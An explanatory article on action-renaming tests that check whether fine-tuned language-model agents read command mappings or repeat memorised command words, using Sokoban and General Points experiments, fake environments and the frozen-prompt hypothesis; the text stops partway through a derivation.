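# Testing whether language-model agents have memorised their commands by renaming the actions

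## What is an action-renaming test, and what is it meant to detect?

An action-renaming test checks whether a language model trained to act in an environment follows the commands in its instructions or only repeats command words from its training. The tester renames the actions, puts the new names in the prompt, and leaves the rest of the task unchanged.

Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s about pushing boxes around a warehouse, makes a convenient example. Here is a small board with walls (#), floor (.), a box (X), the target square where the box belongs (O) and the player (P):

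```
######
#....#
#.O..#
#.X..#
#.P..#
######
```

The player is directly below the box and the target is directly above it, so one step up solves the puzzle. Suppose a language model gets this board in two prompts that differ only in the line about commands.

| Line about commands | Correct move | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with Up, Down, Left or Right. | one step up | Up |
| 1 means up, 2 means down, 3 means left, 4 means right. Answer with a number. | one step up | 1 |

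Both rows show the same move with a different word for it. An *action token* is the word or symbol the model must output to make the environment carry out an action, and the *command mapping* is the rule that fixes which token stands for which action. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the four direction words, the *canonical commands* of that experiment, and then tested them with numbers and other replacements. A *remapping split* is a set of test episodes with the same kind of puzzle but a mapping that never occurred in training.

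### A language model as an agent

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by picking tokens one after another. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a second program, the environment, which holds the state of a puzzle, web shop or database. The environment turns its current state into text, the model writes a response, and the environment searches that response for an action token. If it finds a valid one, it carries out the action and returns the new state to the model as text. In *RAGEN*, a system for training such agents, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this loop in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent has a state and a history and produces an action, and the environment returns a reward and the next state.

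For renaming tests it helps to split the text that goes into the model more finely, as Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, do. In simplified notation, their formula for the agent's action call $a_t$ at round $t$ is

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \text{environment},\ \text{task},\ \text{interface},\ o_0, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the model with parameters $\theta$. It receives a description of the environment, a task, an interface specification and the observations so far, $o_0$ to $o_t$. The interface specification lists each action's name, what the action does, and how to write the call. An action-renaming test changes the names in that specification but not what the actions do.

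Researchers write the prompt for each board by filling in a *prompt template*, a fixed text with gaps in it. The Sokoban template of Lin and colleagues, which follows the one in *RAGEN*, begins with a statement that the model is a Sokoban solver. It then gives the goal, a key to the symbols, the rules about pushing and walls, the four permitted answers and a list of rewards (a tenth of a point off for each move, one point for a box on its target, ten for finishing). Next come a gap for the current board and an instruction to write some thoughts and then an answer between fixed markers. Only the board changes from one ordinary training example to the next.

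### How the training works

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues the training of an existing model on examples of correct behaviour. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a reference response $y^*$, and the training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right]$$

which is the average, over the data set $\mathcal{D}$, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference response. If the reference is "Up" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the example adds about 0.11 to the sum; at a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.3. The model does well by this measure when it imitates. Lin and colleagues produced their Sokoban examples by breadth-first search, a method that tries all short sequences of moves before longer ones, and turned each step of a solution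 into one example. This gave 3,981 pairs of a board and a move.

In those pairs the reference response is only the move, and training on them is called *answer-only fine-tuning*. The alternative is to train on *chain-of-thought*, which is reasoning in words before the answer. Lin and colleagues generated such examples with Qwen3-8B, an open model they had already trained on the task, by sampling 16 responses to each prompt and discarding the wrong ones. The difference matters for renaming because a model that reasons in words can first choose "up" and then find the token for it, while an answer-only model has to output "1" immediately.

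*Reinforcement learning* needs no reference response. The model writes its own responses, a program scores each one with a reward $r(x,y)$, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable, to maximise the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$. The reward may depend on the outcome alone. For an arithmetic puzzle, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gave 5 points for a legal equation that reached the target and deducted 1 point for a legal equation that missed it, 2 for an equation that used numbers not in the puzzle, and 3 for any other illegal answer.

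Researchers usually measure a trained agent by its *success rate*, the share of test episodes in which it solves the task. Lin and colleagues count a Sokoban episode as a success if every box stands on a target within 30 steps. The meaning of the success rate depends on where the test problems come from. In *in-distribution* testing, they come from the same source as the training problems, so the boards may be new, but the grid size, number of boxes and commands stay the same. *Out-of-distribution* testing changes something systematic about the problems. Chu and colleagues, for instance, train under one rule, then count results under that rule as in-distribution and results under a rule absent from training as out-of-distribution.

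Putting new command words in the prompt is an *instruction shift*, while adding a second box or enlarging the grid is a *difficulty shift*. A model may fail after a difficulty shift simply because it plans badly, so a renaming test is informative only to the extent that it changes the instructions without making the task harder.

### The two puzzles

In Sokoban the player moves one square at a time in four directions. Walking into a box pushes it one square, provided the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. On the board above, suppose the player walks round to the target square and pushes the box down instead of up. The box is now against the bottom wall. To push it back up, the player would have to stand where the wall is, so the box can only move left and right along the bottom row, and its target is two rows higher.

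An episode usually takes several moves, each a separate response from the model, so one lucky token is usually not enough to solve a board. An agent given the second prompt has to keep writing numbers until the last box is in place.

General Points, which Chu and colleagues built on an older card-game environment, is an arithmetic puzzle. The model receives four cards from an ordinary deck and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. An expert solver checks beforehand that every hand has a solution. A line in the prompt sets the values of the jack, queen and king. In one version they all count as 10, and in another they count as 11, 12 and 13.

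The formula that makes 24 from an ace, a 3, a king and a 6 depends on the value of the king. If the ace counts as 1 and the king as 10, one solution is $10 \times 3 - 6 \times 1 = 24$. If the king counts as 13 instead, that formula no longer works, but $(13 - 1) \times 6 \div 3 = 24$ does.

General Points is thus less closely related to the Sokoban test, because it remaps the values of symbols and leaves the actions alone. Renaming "up" as "1" does not change the route across the board, whereas changing the value of a king gives the model a new sum to do. In Lin and colleagues' version, General Points is also a single-turn puzzle, in which the model gives one complete answer with no loop of actions and observations. In Chu and colleagues' version, a checking program replies to a wrong equation and the model can try again, up to a limit of five steps. Both puzzles suit the test because their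 prompts contain a line that researchers can hold constant in training and then change in testing.

The model has to list its cards, then the number each card stands for, then the formula, so the tester can see which values it used. However, the sample prompt that Chu and colleagues print for their second rule contradicts itself. The task description makes J, Q and K worth 11, 12 and 13, but the description of the output format lists them as 10. If the models received that text in the experiments, a wrong value would be weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks. The template of Lin and colleagues avoids this problem by inserting the same values in both places.

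### The suspicion

Each Sokoban prompt has two parts, the command mapping $c$ and the board $s$. In ordinary training, $s$ varies between examples, but $c$ is always $c_0$. Two policies could both work out the right direction but choose their output differently. Policy A outputs the token that the prompt's mapping assigns to that direction, while Policy B outputs "Up", "Down", "Left" or "Right", whatever the mapping.

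The two policies give the same response to every prompt that contains $c_0$, so they have the same supervised loss and earn the same reward under reinforcement learning. More training data of the same kind will not separate them. They also have the same success rate, which can be perfect, on any in-distribution test, however many new boards it contains, because the new boards come with $c_0$ too. When the opening board comes with the numerical mapping instead, A outputs "1", while B outputs "Up", which the environment does not accept.

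An action-renaming test is meant to detect whether an agent has memorised its commands instead of reading its instructions. "Reading" here means only that the agent's output depends in the right way on the mapping between names and actions. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) make the same point about tools in *One Task, Many Interfaces*. On a fixed interface, a policy that uses tool descriptions makes the same calls as one that relies on familiar names, so the training objective does not favour the first. They class the second as shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that happens to work in the training data. Gu and colleagues conclude that a high score on the original interface is not by itself evidence that an agent understands its tools, since a memorised pattern of calls would earn the same score.

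In this argument, "memorised" refers only to policy B's last step, where it turns a direction into a fixed word. The policy may still plan well and solve boards it has never seen. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the capacity to produce near-exact copies of training examples, which policy B need not do. Tajdini and colleagues make this distinction too. They note that such a policy can succeed on new tasks under its old interface, so its fault is a failure to generalise across interfaces rather than a fit to noise in the examples.

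The argument shows that the fine-tuning data do not determine whether a model learns policy A or policy B, so training with a fixed prompt need not produce B. Researchers often fine-tune models that have already been trained to follow instructions, and a model might keep that ability through thousands of examples in which it makes no difference. A model might also fall between the two policies, putting some probability on "1" and some on "Up". Researchers cannot tell from an ordinary test score where a model falls, so they have to change $c$ to find out.

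Tool names change in practice. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* records a new name, in April 2025, for the tool Claude models use to edit files, and Cloudflare's *Tool and prompt aliases for MCP server portals* (2026) announces a feature that lets administrators rename other companies' tools before an agent sees them. An agent that behaves like policy B would keep calling the old names after such a change, and the people who deployed it could not have foreseen this from its earlier test scores.

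## How is the test built so that only the commands change?

To distinguish policy A from policy B, a tester has to change the command mapping without changing the puzzle. Renaming the moves in Sokoban does this. Researchers have used other changes for the same purpose, but those isolate the command mapping less well. A short formal argument shows which changes meet this requirement.

### What a renaming preserves

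The environment has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for each next state and a reward $R(s,a)$. In Sokoban, a state is an arrangement of the player and the boxes on a board, the actions are the four moves, and each move has only one possible result. Words enter only through the command mapping, a function $\sigma$ from actions to tokens. The environment looks up the action $\sigma^{-1}(t)$ for each token $t$, so $\sigma$ must be one-to-one, with a different token for each action.

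Let $\sigma_0$ be the training mapping and $\sigma$ a new one. The outputs $\sigma_0(a_1), \dots, \sigma_0(a_n)$ under the old mapping and $\sigma(a_1), \dots, \sigma(a_n)$ under the new one cause the same moves, so they lead through the same states and earn the same rewards. Every solution therefore has exactly one counterpart, of the same length. The dead ends are the same too, and a limit on the number of steps cuts off the same attempts. If $a^*(s)$ is the best action in state $s$, the right output is

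$$\sigma(a^*(s)).$$

(If two moves are equally good, both of their tokens are right.) Policy A outputs $\sigma(a^*(s))$, and policy B outputs $\sigma_0(a^*(s))$.

This is a special case of a result about Markov decision processes, which are environments where the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines a relabelling of one such process as another by a one-to-one map $f$ between their states and, for each state $s$, a one-to-one map $g_s$ between their actions, such that

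$$p(\tilde{s}, r \mid s, a) = p'(f(\tilde{s}), r \mid f(s), g_s(a)).$$

That is, taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $\tilde{s}$ and reward $r$ with the same probability as the corresponding action in the corresponding state. An optimal policy for the relabelled process therefore translates back into an optimal policy for the original. In the Sokoban test, $f$ leaves every state unchanged and $g_s$ is the same in every state. This result applies to the environment and doesn't establish whether a language model can use the new tokens as easily as the old ones.

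Tajdini and colleagues define a harmless change more broadly than this. They count a change to an interface as preserving its semantics if the tool that solves the task is still available and still solves it, even if the tool's position in the list or the other options have changed. But with extra options, the old and new actions no longer match one-to-one, and an agent might fail because a new option distracted it.

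### What has to be in the prompt

The prompt must state the new mapping, or the agent has to discover it by trial and error. *Show-Harness* (2026) tests both cases with a robot-control agent that runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and puts objects on a plate. The researchers varied only the six commands for moving the robot. With arbitrary symbols and a written explanation of each, the agent did nearly as well as with meaningful names. Without the explanation, it had to try the symbols and watch what happened, and it succeeded in only 1 of 20 episodes and worked out 23.3% of the mappings correctly. The experiment is small, but a gap that large means a renaming test without a stated mapping would measure how well the agent explores instead of how well it reads the prompt.

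The tester also has to remove the old commands everywhere the prompt presents them as valid answers. Wang and colleagues' Sokoban prompt lists them as available actions and uses them again in a sample answer that goes right twice and then up. Renaming them only in the list would give the model contradictory instructions. Lin and colleagues' template has the four answers in one place, so it does not have this problem.

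The prompt for a remapping split still contains the old words, because a statement such as "1 = up" explains the new token by the old one. Gu and colleagues instead keep a detailed description of what each function does, so that the agent does not have to infer it from the name. The equivalent in Sokoban would be "1 moves the player one row towards the top of the board".

### The splits

Lin and colleagues trained their Sokoban models only with the canonical commands, on 6×6 boards with one box. Their three remapping splits also use 6×6 boards with one box.

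| | up | down | left | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Up | Down | Left | Right |
| Numerical | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Alphabetical | A | B | C | D |
| Random | \* | & | 1 | M |

All of these are one-to-one, and each token means the same thing in every state, so they are pure renamings. None of the new tokens is also a symbol on the map, where O, X, P and S already have meanings.

Three more splits keep the canonical commands and make the puzzle harder. LargerSokoban has a 10×10 grid with one box, TwoBoxesSokoban a 6×6 grid with two boxes, and ComplexSokoban a 10×10 grid with two boxes. The outer ring of a board is wall, so a 6×6 grid has at most 16 squares for the player and the box, which allows at most 16 × 15 = 240 arrangements. None of the three renamings changes that number. A second box raises the maximum to 1,680, and a 10×10 grid allows up to 4,032 arrangements with one box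 and 124,992 with two.

The 30-step limit applies to every split. Renaming the actions does not change its effect, but the limit leaves less room for detours on larger boards, where solutions tend to be longer. Lin and colleagues use search to check that each puzzle they generate can be solved within 30 steps.

According to the paper's main text, the demonstrations come only from 6×6 boards with one box, but an appendix on generating the training data describes grids from 6×6 to 10×10 with one or two boxes. If the training set did include larger boards, the difficulty splits would differ less from training than they appear to. The remapping splits would be unaffected, since they depend only on the commands.

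For General Points, Lin and colleagues sampled 10,000 demonstrations from the 800,000 in the data set of Chu and colleagues, all with the jack, queen and king worth 10. Their test splits are:

- All-5 and All-7, where the three face cards are all worth 5 or all worth 7;
- All-12, where they are all worth 12, and Regular, where they are worth 11, 12 and 13;
- Large numbers, with at least one number from 14 to 19, a range absent from training;
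- Five cards, with five numbers to combine instead of four.

Lin and colleagues classify All-5 and All-7 as changes of instruction only. They call All-12 and Regular mixed because these variants also introduce numbers above 10, which a model trained with face cards worth 10 has never had to calculate with. A table in their appendix lists All-12 with the instruction variants, but the reasoning in the main text is more convincing. With the main text's classification, the splits from both puzzles fit into one grid.

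| | No harder than training | Harder than training |
|---|---|---|
| **Training commands or values** | Sokoban: 6×6, one box. General Points: four cards, J = Q = K = 10 | Sokoban: LargerSokoban, TwoBoxesSokoban, ComplexSokoban. General Points: Large numbers, Five cards |
| **New commands or values** | Sokoban: Numerical, Alphabetical, Random. General Points: All-5, All-7 | Sokoban: none. General Points: All-12, Regular |

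The bottom right-hand corner is empty for Sokoban, so no Sokoban model had to use new commands on a harder board. This design would not reveal a model that reads a mapping reliably on easy boards but falls back on its old words when planning becomes difficult. General Points does have splits in that corner, including Regular, the rule that Chu and colleagues used for their out-of-distribution test. By this classification, their test changed the instructions and the difficulty together.

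### New card values change the arithmetic

The "No harder than training" column is accurate for Sokoban but only approximate for All-5 and All-7. For hands with three face cards and one card from ace (worth 1) to 10, one can work out by hand which fourth cards allow a total of 24 at each face-card value.

| Face cards worth | Fourth cards that allow 24 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 10 + 10 + 10 − 6 |
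| 5 | ace, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5) |
| 7 | 3, 4 | 4 × (7 − 7 ÷ 7) |
| 12 | ace, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 10 | 12 × 12 − 10 × 12 |

One of the ten hands is solvable under the training rule, compared with five when the face cards are worth 5, two when they are worth 7 and seven when they are worth 12. Three kings and a 4 have no solution under the training rule but at least one under each of the others. The rule changes are therefore not just relabellings, because a one-to-one map between formulas cannot match a hand that has a winning formula with a hand that has none. Hands of this type make up only about 3% of deals from a full deck, so the table does not show how much solvability changes overall.

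The mix of numbers also changes. Under the training rule, the tens and face cards are worth 10, which is 16 of the 52 cards in a full deck. Under All-5, only the four tens are worth 10, and 16 cards are worth 5. A model that has become good at sums with several tens can use that skill less often, even if it reads the new values perfectly. All-5 and All-7 hands may be no harder on average than the training hands, and could even be easier, but they are different problems, so a fall in the success rate could come from the arithmetic.

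A hand without face cards is the same problem under every rule, so it cannot be used to distinguish policy A from policy B. About a third of random four-card deals (91,390 of 270,725) have no face cards. Chu and colleagues therefore require at least one face card in each hand of their out-of-distribution test, and Lin and colleagues do the same for All-12 and Regular. Lin and colleagues do not state this rule for All-5 and All-7, but one of their answer-only models scored zero on both, which would be odd if a third of the hands could be answered as before. Sokoban needs no such filter, because every move needs a token.

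### From compass directions to left and right

Chu and colleagues also tested a new set of commands in V-IRL, a navigation environment. The agent follows a written route through a real city, turning at intersections, walking forward and stopping at the destination. In training, it turns by naming one of eight compass directions, such as north or southwest. In the out-of-distribution test, the only turns are left, right, slightly left and slightly right, where "slightly" means 45 degrees instead of 90.

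One version has eight turns and the other has four, so this is not a one-to-one renaming. The translation also depends on which way the agent is facing. West is to the left of an agent facing north but to the right of one facing south. An agent facing north can turn west, east, northwest or northeast with one new command, but it needs two to face south.

*Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) describes a looser relation, the *MDP homomorphism*, which Ravindran and Barto proposed in 2001. It preserves the best achievable value, but several actions may correspond to one, and the correspondence may differ from state to state. V-IRL roughly fits this description, because Chu and colleagues score each action only by whether it is the correct one at that point of the route. If a single turn is enough, the correct compass turn corresponds to the correct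 relative turn, and the seven wrong compass turns correspond to the three wrong relative ones. A perfect agent could then score equally well in both versions, but it could not translate between them with a fixed list of the form "1 means up", because it would also need to know its heading.

The text of the route gives both kinds of direction, as in "turn left to face east", so an agent could sometimes copy "left" without knowing its heading, just as it copied "east" in training. Copying does not always work, because the text does not distinguish 45-degree turns from 90-degree ones. In one route that Chu and colleagues print, the agent faces east and then has to "turn left to face northeast". This is a 45-degree turn, so the command should be "slightly left", but the agent can work this out only if it remembers that it was facing east. For the first turn of a route, the text does not give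 the starting direction.

Another problem is that one printed route has the agent face east, walk to the next intersection and then turn right to face north. Unless the street bends a long way round, a right turn from east leads south. An agent that copies the word "north" and an agent that calculates the turn would therefore face different ways. A low score may reflect memorised compass words, poor tracking of the heading or faulty route descriptions, and the score alone does not distinguish between them.

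### Two earlier designs

The idea of varying instructions and difficulty separately comes partly from mathematics. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from 279 competition problems from the hardest level of a widely used collection. Twelve doctoral students rewrote each problem in two ways. A *simple perturbation* can still be solved by the original method, while a *hard perturbation* makes a small change that stops that method from working. Both stay as close as possible to the original wording but have a new answer, so a model cannot succeed by repeating a memorised one.

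One of the originals asks for the probability that three people, chosen at random from ten around a table, sit in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but now the second presenter must be in the middle. That has a probability of 1/3, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. Across the set, OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the originals, 95% of the simple versions and 78% of the hard ones. The simple and hard versions both differ only slightly from the original text, so the amount of rewording does not explain the gap.

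Lin and colleagues credit this work with part of their design, but the two do not match exactly. Renaming the actions in Sokoban is milder than a simple perturbation, because it changes what the model writes but not the solution. All-5 is closer to a simple perturbation, since the model must find a new formula by the same kind of search. Their difficulty splits are not really hard perturbations, because a search procedure that solves a 6×6 board also solves a 10×10 board, but takes longer. In the seating problem, by contrast, the original method gives the wrong answer to the new version.

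Both designs require the answer to change. If a new mapping kept "Up" for up and renamed the other three moves, policy B would still be right on every upward move. Each of the three Sokoban mappings replaces all four words.

The other forerunner is *RAGEN*, in which Wang and colleagues tested their agents on a split called SokobanNewVocab. This split renames the symbols on the map but not the actions. Letters such as W, G and C replace the usual symbols for walls, boxes and so on, and the agent still answers with Up, Down, Left and Right. In the notation above, $f$ changes and $\sigma$ does not. This tests whether the agent reads the key to the map, which policy B could do perfectly. The agents had little trouble with it. In one comparison, they solved 31.6% of these boards and 33.6% of ordinary ones.

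*RAGEN* also tests agents on a harder setting than the one they trained on, but it changes grid size and the number of boxes at once, from a 6×6 grid with one box to an 8×8 grid with two. Lin and colleagues test each change separately before combining them, and they also test renamed actions, which *RAGEN* does not.

### Which tokens to use

Gu and colleagues use two kinds of pure renaming, which test different things. In a *synonym-based* perturbation, the new name has a related meaning, as if the Sokoban prompt said "North" for up. In a *symbol-based* perturbation, the new name means nothing by itself, so the agent has to rely on the description. Synonyms are easier because the agent could guess what "North" does without looking at the mapping. Passing with symbols is therefore better evidence that the agent reads the mapping. Failing even with the help of synonyms more strongly suggests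 that it still relies on the old names.

The three Sokoban splits are all of the symbol type, but not every symbol in them is neutral. In the Alphabetical split D means right, so an agent that abbreviates "down" to D would output a valid command but move in the wrong direction. Players of computer games may also associate A and D with left and right, because those keys usually move a character in those directions. That fits D but clashes with A, which means up here. The digits are less likely to cause this kind of confusion.

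All three mappings also list the directions in the order up, down, left, right, which is the order of the answers in the training prompt. A model could pass by using the first token listed for up and the second for down, without connecting each token with the word next to it. Such a model would still be using the prompt, but it would fail on a mapping listed in a different order, such as "1 = left, 2 = up, 3 = right, 4 = down".

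A third option is to keep the familiar words and swap their meanings, for instance "Up means down, Down means up, Left means right, Right means left". None of the Sokoban splits does this. Four words can be assigned to four directions in 24 ways, and in nine of these no word keeps its old meaning. On the board in the previous section, one step up solves the puzzle. Under the swapped mapping, policy B would still answer "Up", and the environment would accept the word and try to move the player down, into the bottom wall. The player would not move, and policy B would answer "Up" again until it ran out of steps. Policy A would answer "Down" and solve the board.

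A swap would help with one ambiguity in the existing splits. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to output only the four direction words, but the model still uses the prompt to determine which word stands for which move. It would fail on digits, letters and symbols, just as policy B does, but it would pass when the words' meanings are swapped. But a swap also makes the prompt contradict the words' ordinary meanings, which the model learned long before fine-tuning. A failure might therefore have little to do with the Sokoban training, so the tester would need to run the same swap on the model before fine-tuning.

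*RAGEN* has a test that resembles a swap, but the model may have to guess the new meanings. Its bandit game offers two options, each named after a profession. One always pays 0.15, and the other pays 1 with a probability of a quarter and otherwise nothing, which is better on average. In training, the riskier-sounding profession has the riskier payoff, and a split called BanditRev reverses this. In the prompt they print for the game, Wang and colleagues tell the model that the payoffs are related to the names and ask it to guess from their symbolic meaning, without stating which name goes with which payoff. If BanditRev uses the same text, a model that follows its instructions will tend to choose the worse option. A swap in Sokoban would avoid this by stating the new meanings in the prompt.

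## Why do models trained on fixed commands fail when the commands are renamed?

Lin and colleagues gave answer-only fine-tuning to two open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then ran them on the splits with changed instructions. They obtained these success rates:

| Puzzle | Model | Training commands or values | New commands or values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Qwen | 0.98 | Numerical 0, Alphabetical 0, Random 0 |
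| Sokoban | Llama | 0.92 | Numerical 0, Alphabetical 0, Random 0 |
| General Points | Qwen | 0.61 | All-5 0.23, All-7 0.25 |
| General Points | Llama | 0.71 | All-5 0, All-7 0 |

In Sokoban, both models went from solving nearly every board to solving none, as policy B would. Even a model that picked among the four new tokens at random should occasionally solve an easy board within 30 steps, so a score of 0 suggests that the environment received hardly any valid tokens. In General Points, Llama also fell to 0, but Qwen kept more than a third of its success rate.

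Each score comes from a single checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Lin and colleagues chose the one with the best average over all the splits except the fake environment, a test described below. That average includes the renamed splits, so the zeros don't come from choosing checkpoints by their ordinary score alone. An earlier checkpoint may still have done better on renamed boards but had a lower average because it did worse on everything else. In a second set of Sokoban runs, with 5 passes over the training data instead of 15, both models again scored 0 on all three renamings.

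### How the failure develops

On the changed prompts, success usually rose briefly early in training and then collapsed to near zero. To find out why, Lin and colleagues measured *instruction validity*, the share of responses that use the tokens or values the current prompt prescribes, whether or not the move is right. If the prompt uses the numerical mapping and the best move is up, "1" is valid and right, "3" is valid but wrong, and "Up" is invalid even though it names the right direction.

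Validity began high and then dropped quickly in three of the four combinations of model and puzzle (Qwen kept a moderate level in General Points). So the models could follow an unfamiliar command line at the start and lost this ability during fine-tuning. This took little training, since at 128 examples per update, one pass over the Sokoban data is about 31 updates and all 15 passes are fewer than 500.

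The measure is stricter in General Points than in Sokoban. In Sokoban it only checks the vocabulary, so a model that used the new tokens in the wrong order would still get full marks. In General Points a response is valid only if it gives the face cards their new values and contains a legal equation, so a low score can come from bad syntax as well as from old values.

Validity helps to explain why success rises before it falls. A General Points response cannot succeed under the new rule unless it is valid, so

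$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{valid}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{valid}).$$

Fine-tuning raises the second factor by improving the model's arithmetic, while the first factor falls. With invented numbers, the product might be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 early on, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 later, and 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 at the end.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same explanation for its own General Points experiments. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision was trained with all face cards worth 10 and tested with the jack, queen and king worth 11, 12 and 13. The model had learned the output format by checkpoint 50. Accuracy under the new rule peaked at checkpoint 140 and then declined through checkpoint 1,100, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Between checkpoints 50 and 140, the model assigned steadily less probability to the reference responses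 for the new rule, yet it solved more hands. According to Jin and colleagues, it used the new card values less often, but got the formula right more often when it did use them.

Their breakdown of errors does not clearly support the first half of that explanation. The share of steps with wrong numbers in the formula should have grown, but it was 4.3% at checkpoint 50 and 3.8% at checkpoint 140. The validity curves of Lin and colleagues are more direct evidence, and their test values, 5 and 7, are familiar numbers. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) also reports an early peak followed by a decline, but it shares a figure caption almost word for word with the paper by Jin and colleagues, so it is probably related work and not an independent replication.

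### The fake environment

Low validity shows that the environment cannot use the model's answers, but not what those answers are. The model would have zero success and zero validity if the unfamiliar command line confused it so badly that it could no longer plan, or if it still planned well but wrote its moves in the old words.

Lin and colleagues separated these cases by building a *fake environment*, where the prompt gives the new commands but the scoring accepts only the old ones. In their Sokoban version, the prompt contains an instruction to answer with numbers, but the environment carries out only Up, Down, Left and Right, so a model that follows the instruction should fail.

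Policies A and B from the first section, together with a policy C that cannot solve the puzzle, should produce these results:

| | Original test | Renamed test | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A reads the mapping | high | high | 0 |
| Policy B repeats the old words | high | 0 | high |
| Policy C cannot solve the puzzle | low | low | low |

One step up solves the board from the first section. Suppose policy C reads the mapping but wrongly chooses left. The original prompt requires a direction word, so A and B output "Up" and solve the board, while C outputs "Left" and moves away from the box.

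Now the prompt has the numerical mapping. A outputs "1", B outputs "Up" and C outputs "3". In the renamed test, the environment moves the player up for A and left for C, and it cannot use B's answer. In the fake environment, the prompt is the same, so the outputs are the same. Of the three, the environment accepts only "Up", so only B solves the board.

A model confused by the new command line would do well on the original test and fail the other two. Distinguishing this model from policy B requires the fake environment.

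In the fake environments, Qwen scored 0.93 and Llama 0.90 on Sokoban, and Llama scored 0.68 on General Points. These scores are close to the ordinary ones, so in all three cases the model kept its skill when the prompt changed, but used the old words or card values. In Sokoban, the models had to keep using the old words, against the prompt, until the box was in place.

The small gaps between ordinary and fake scores are probably not worth interpreting, because they changed from run to run. In the shorter Sokoban runs, Qwen scored 0.99 on the original test and 0.98 in the fake environment, while Llama scored 0.92 and 0.83. The fake Sokoban test covers only the numerical mapping, so the conclusion that the models also used the old words with letters and mixed symbols is an extrapolation, though their scores of 0 there are consistent with it.

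### Counting only the puzzles a model can solve

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) apply the logic of the fake environment to ordinary questions. They ask a model to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. They then score the response against the original answer key, so a high score means the model ignored the request.

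The raw score mixes two things, since a model can also get a low score because it does not know the answer. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore count only the questions that the model answers correctly under the normal instruction. If $y$ is the original answer, $\hat{y}^{\text{s}}$ the response to the standard instruction and $\hat{y}^{\text{ns}}$ the response to the changed one, their failure rate is

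$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{\text{ns}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{s}} = y).$$

The equivalent for Lin and colleagues would be the share of solved puzzles that a model also solves in the fake environment. Their published scores do not give this share, but they do set limits to it. If a model solves a fraction $p$ of the puzzles in the original test and a fraction $q$ of the same puzzles in the fake one, the share lies between $(p + q - 1)/p$ (or 0, if that is negative) and $q/p$ (or 1, if that is greater). Assuming that both tests used the same or equivalent puzzles, this gives:

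| Puzzle and model | Original | Fake | Share of solved puzzles also solved in the fake test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen | 0.98 | 0.93 | 93% to 95% |
| Sokoban, Llama | 0.92 | 0.90 | 89% to 98% |
| General Points, Llama | 0.71 | 0.68 | 55% to 96% |
| General Points, Qwen | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0% to 2% |

The two Sokoban results leave little doubt. The range for Llama in General Points is wide, but a value near the top is much more likely, because one near the bottom would mean the model solved many hands in the fake test that it had failed in the original.

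Farajidizaji and Raina also found that a model can ignore a changed instruction even without narrow fine-tuning on a fixed prompt. They gave Qwen3.5 models with general instruction training three sets of multiple-choice questions and asked for an incorrect option. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still chose the correct option for 71% to 96% of the questions it could answer, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so for 0.5% to 4%. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, the largest model ignored the request more often than the 9-billion-parameter model.

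A high fake score at the end of training does not by itself prove that the training caused the problem. In the Sokoban experiment, the validity curve provides the missing evidence. It starts high, so the two models could use the new commands early in fine-tuning. But both are small models from 2024, and given the effect of size in the later study, a much larger model might not lose the ability as quickly.

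### The frozen-prompt hypothesis

Lin and colleagues propose that the fixed prompt causes the failure. Under their *frozen-prompt hypothesis*, the model learns to connect the parts of the input that vary, such as the board or the cards, with solutions, and to ignore the parts that never vary, such as the line about commands or face cards. When the tester changes that line, the model keeps responding as it did before.

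The first section showed that policies A and B have the same training loss. The hypothesis needs something more, namely a reason why training should lead to B when A would do just as well. One possible reason appears when the loss is split into two parts. Let $V$ be the set of four direction words, $c_0$ the training mapping and $s$ the board. If the right answer is "Up", then

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{Up} \mid c_0, s) = -\log \pi_\theta(V \mid c_0, s) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(\text{Up} \mid V, c_0, s).$$

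The first term on the right depends on how likely the model is to output any of the four words, and the second on how likely it is to output the correct one when it outputs one of the four. If the model gives the four words a combined probability of 0.6, and half of that goes to the correct word, "Up", the loss is 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20.

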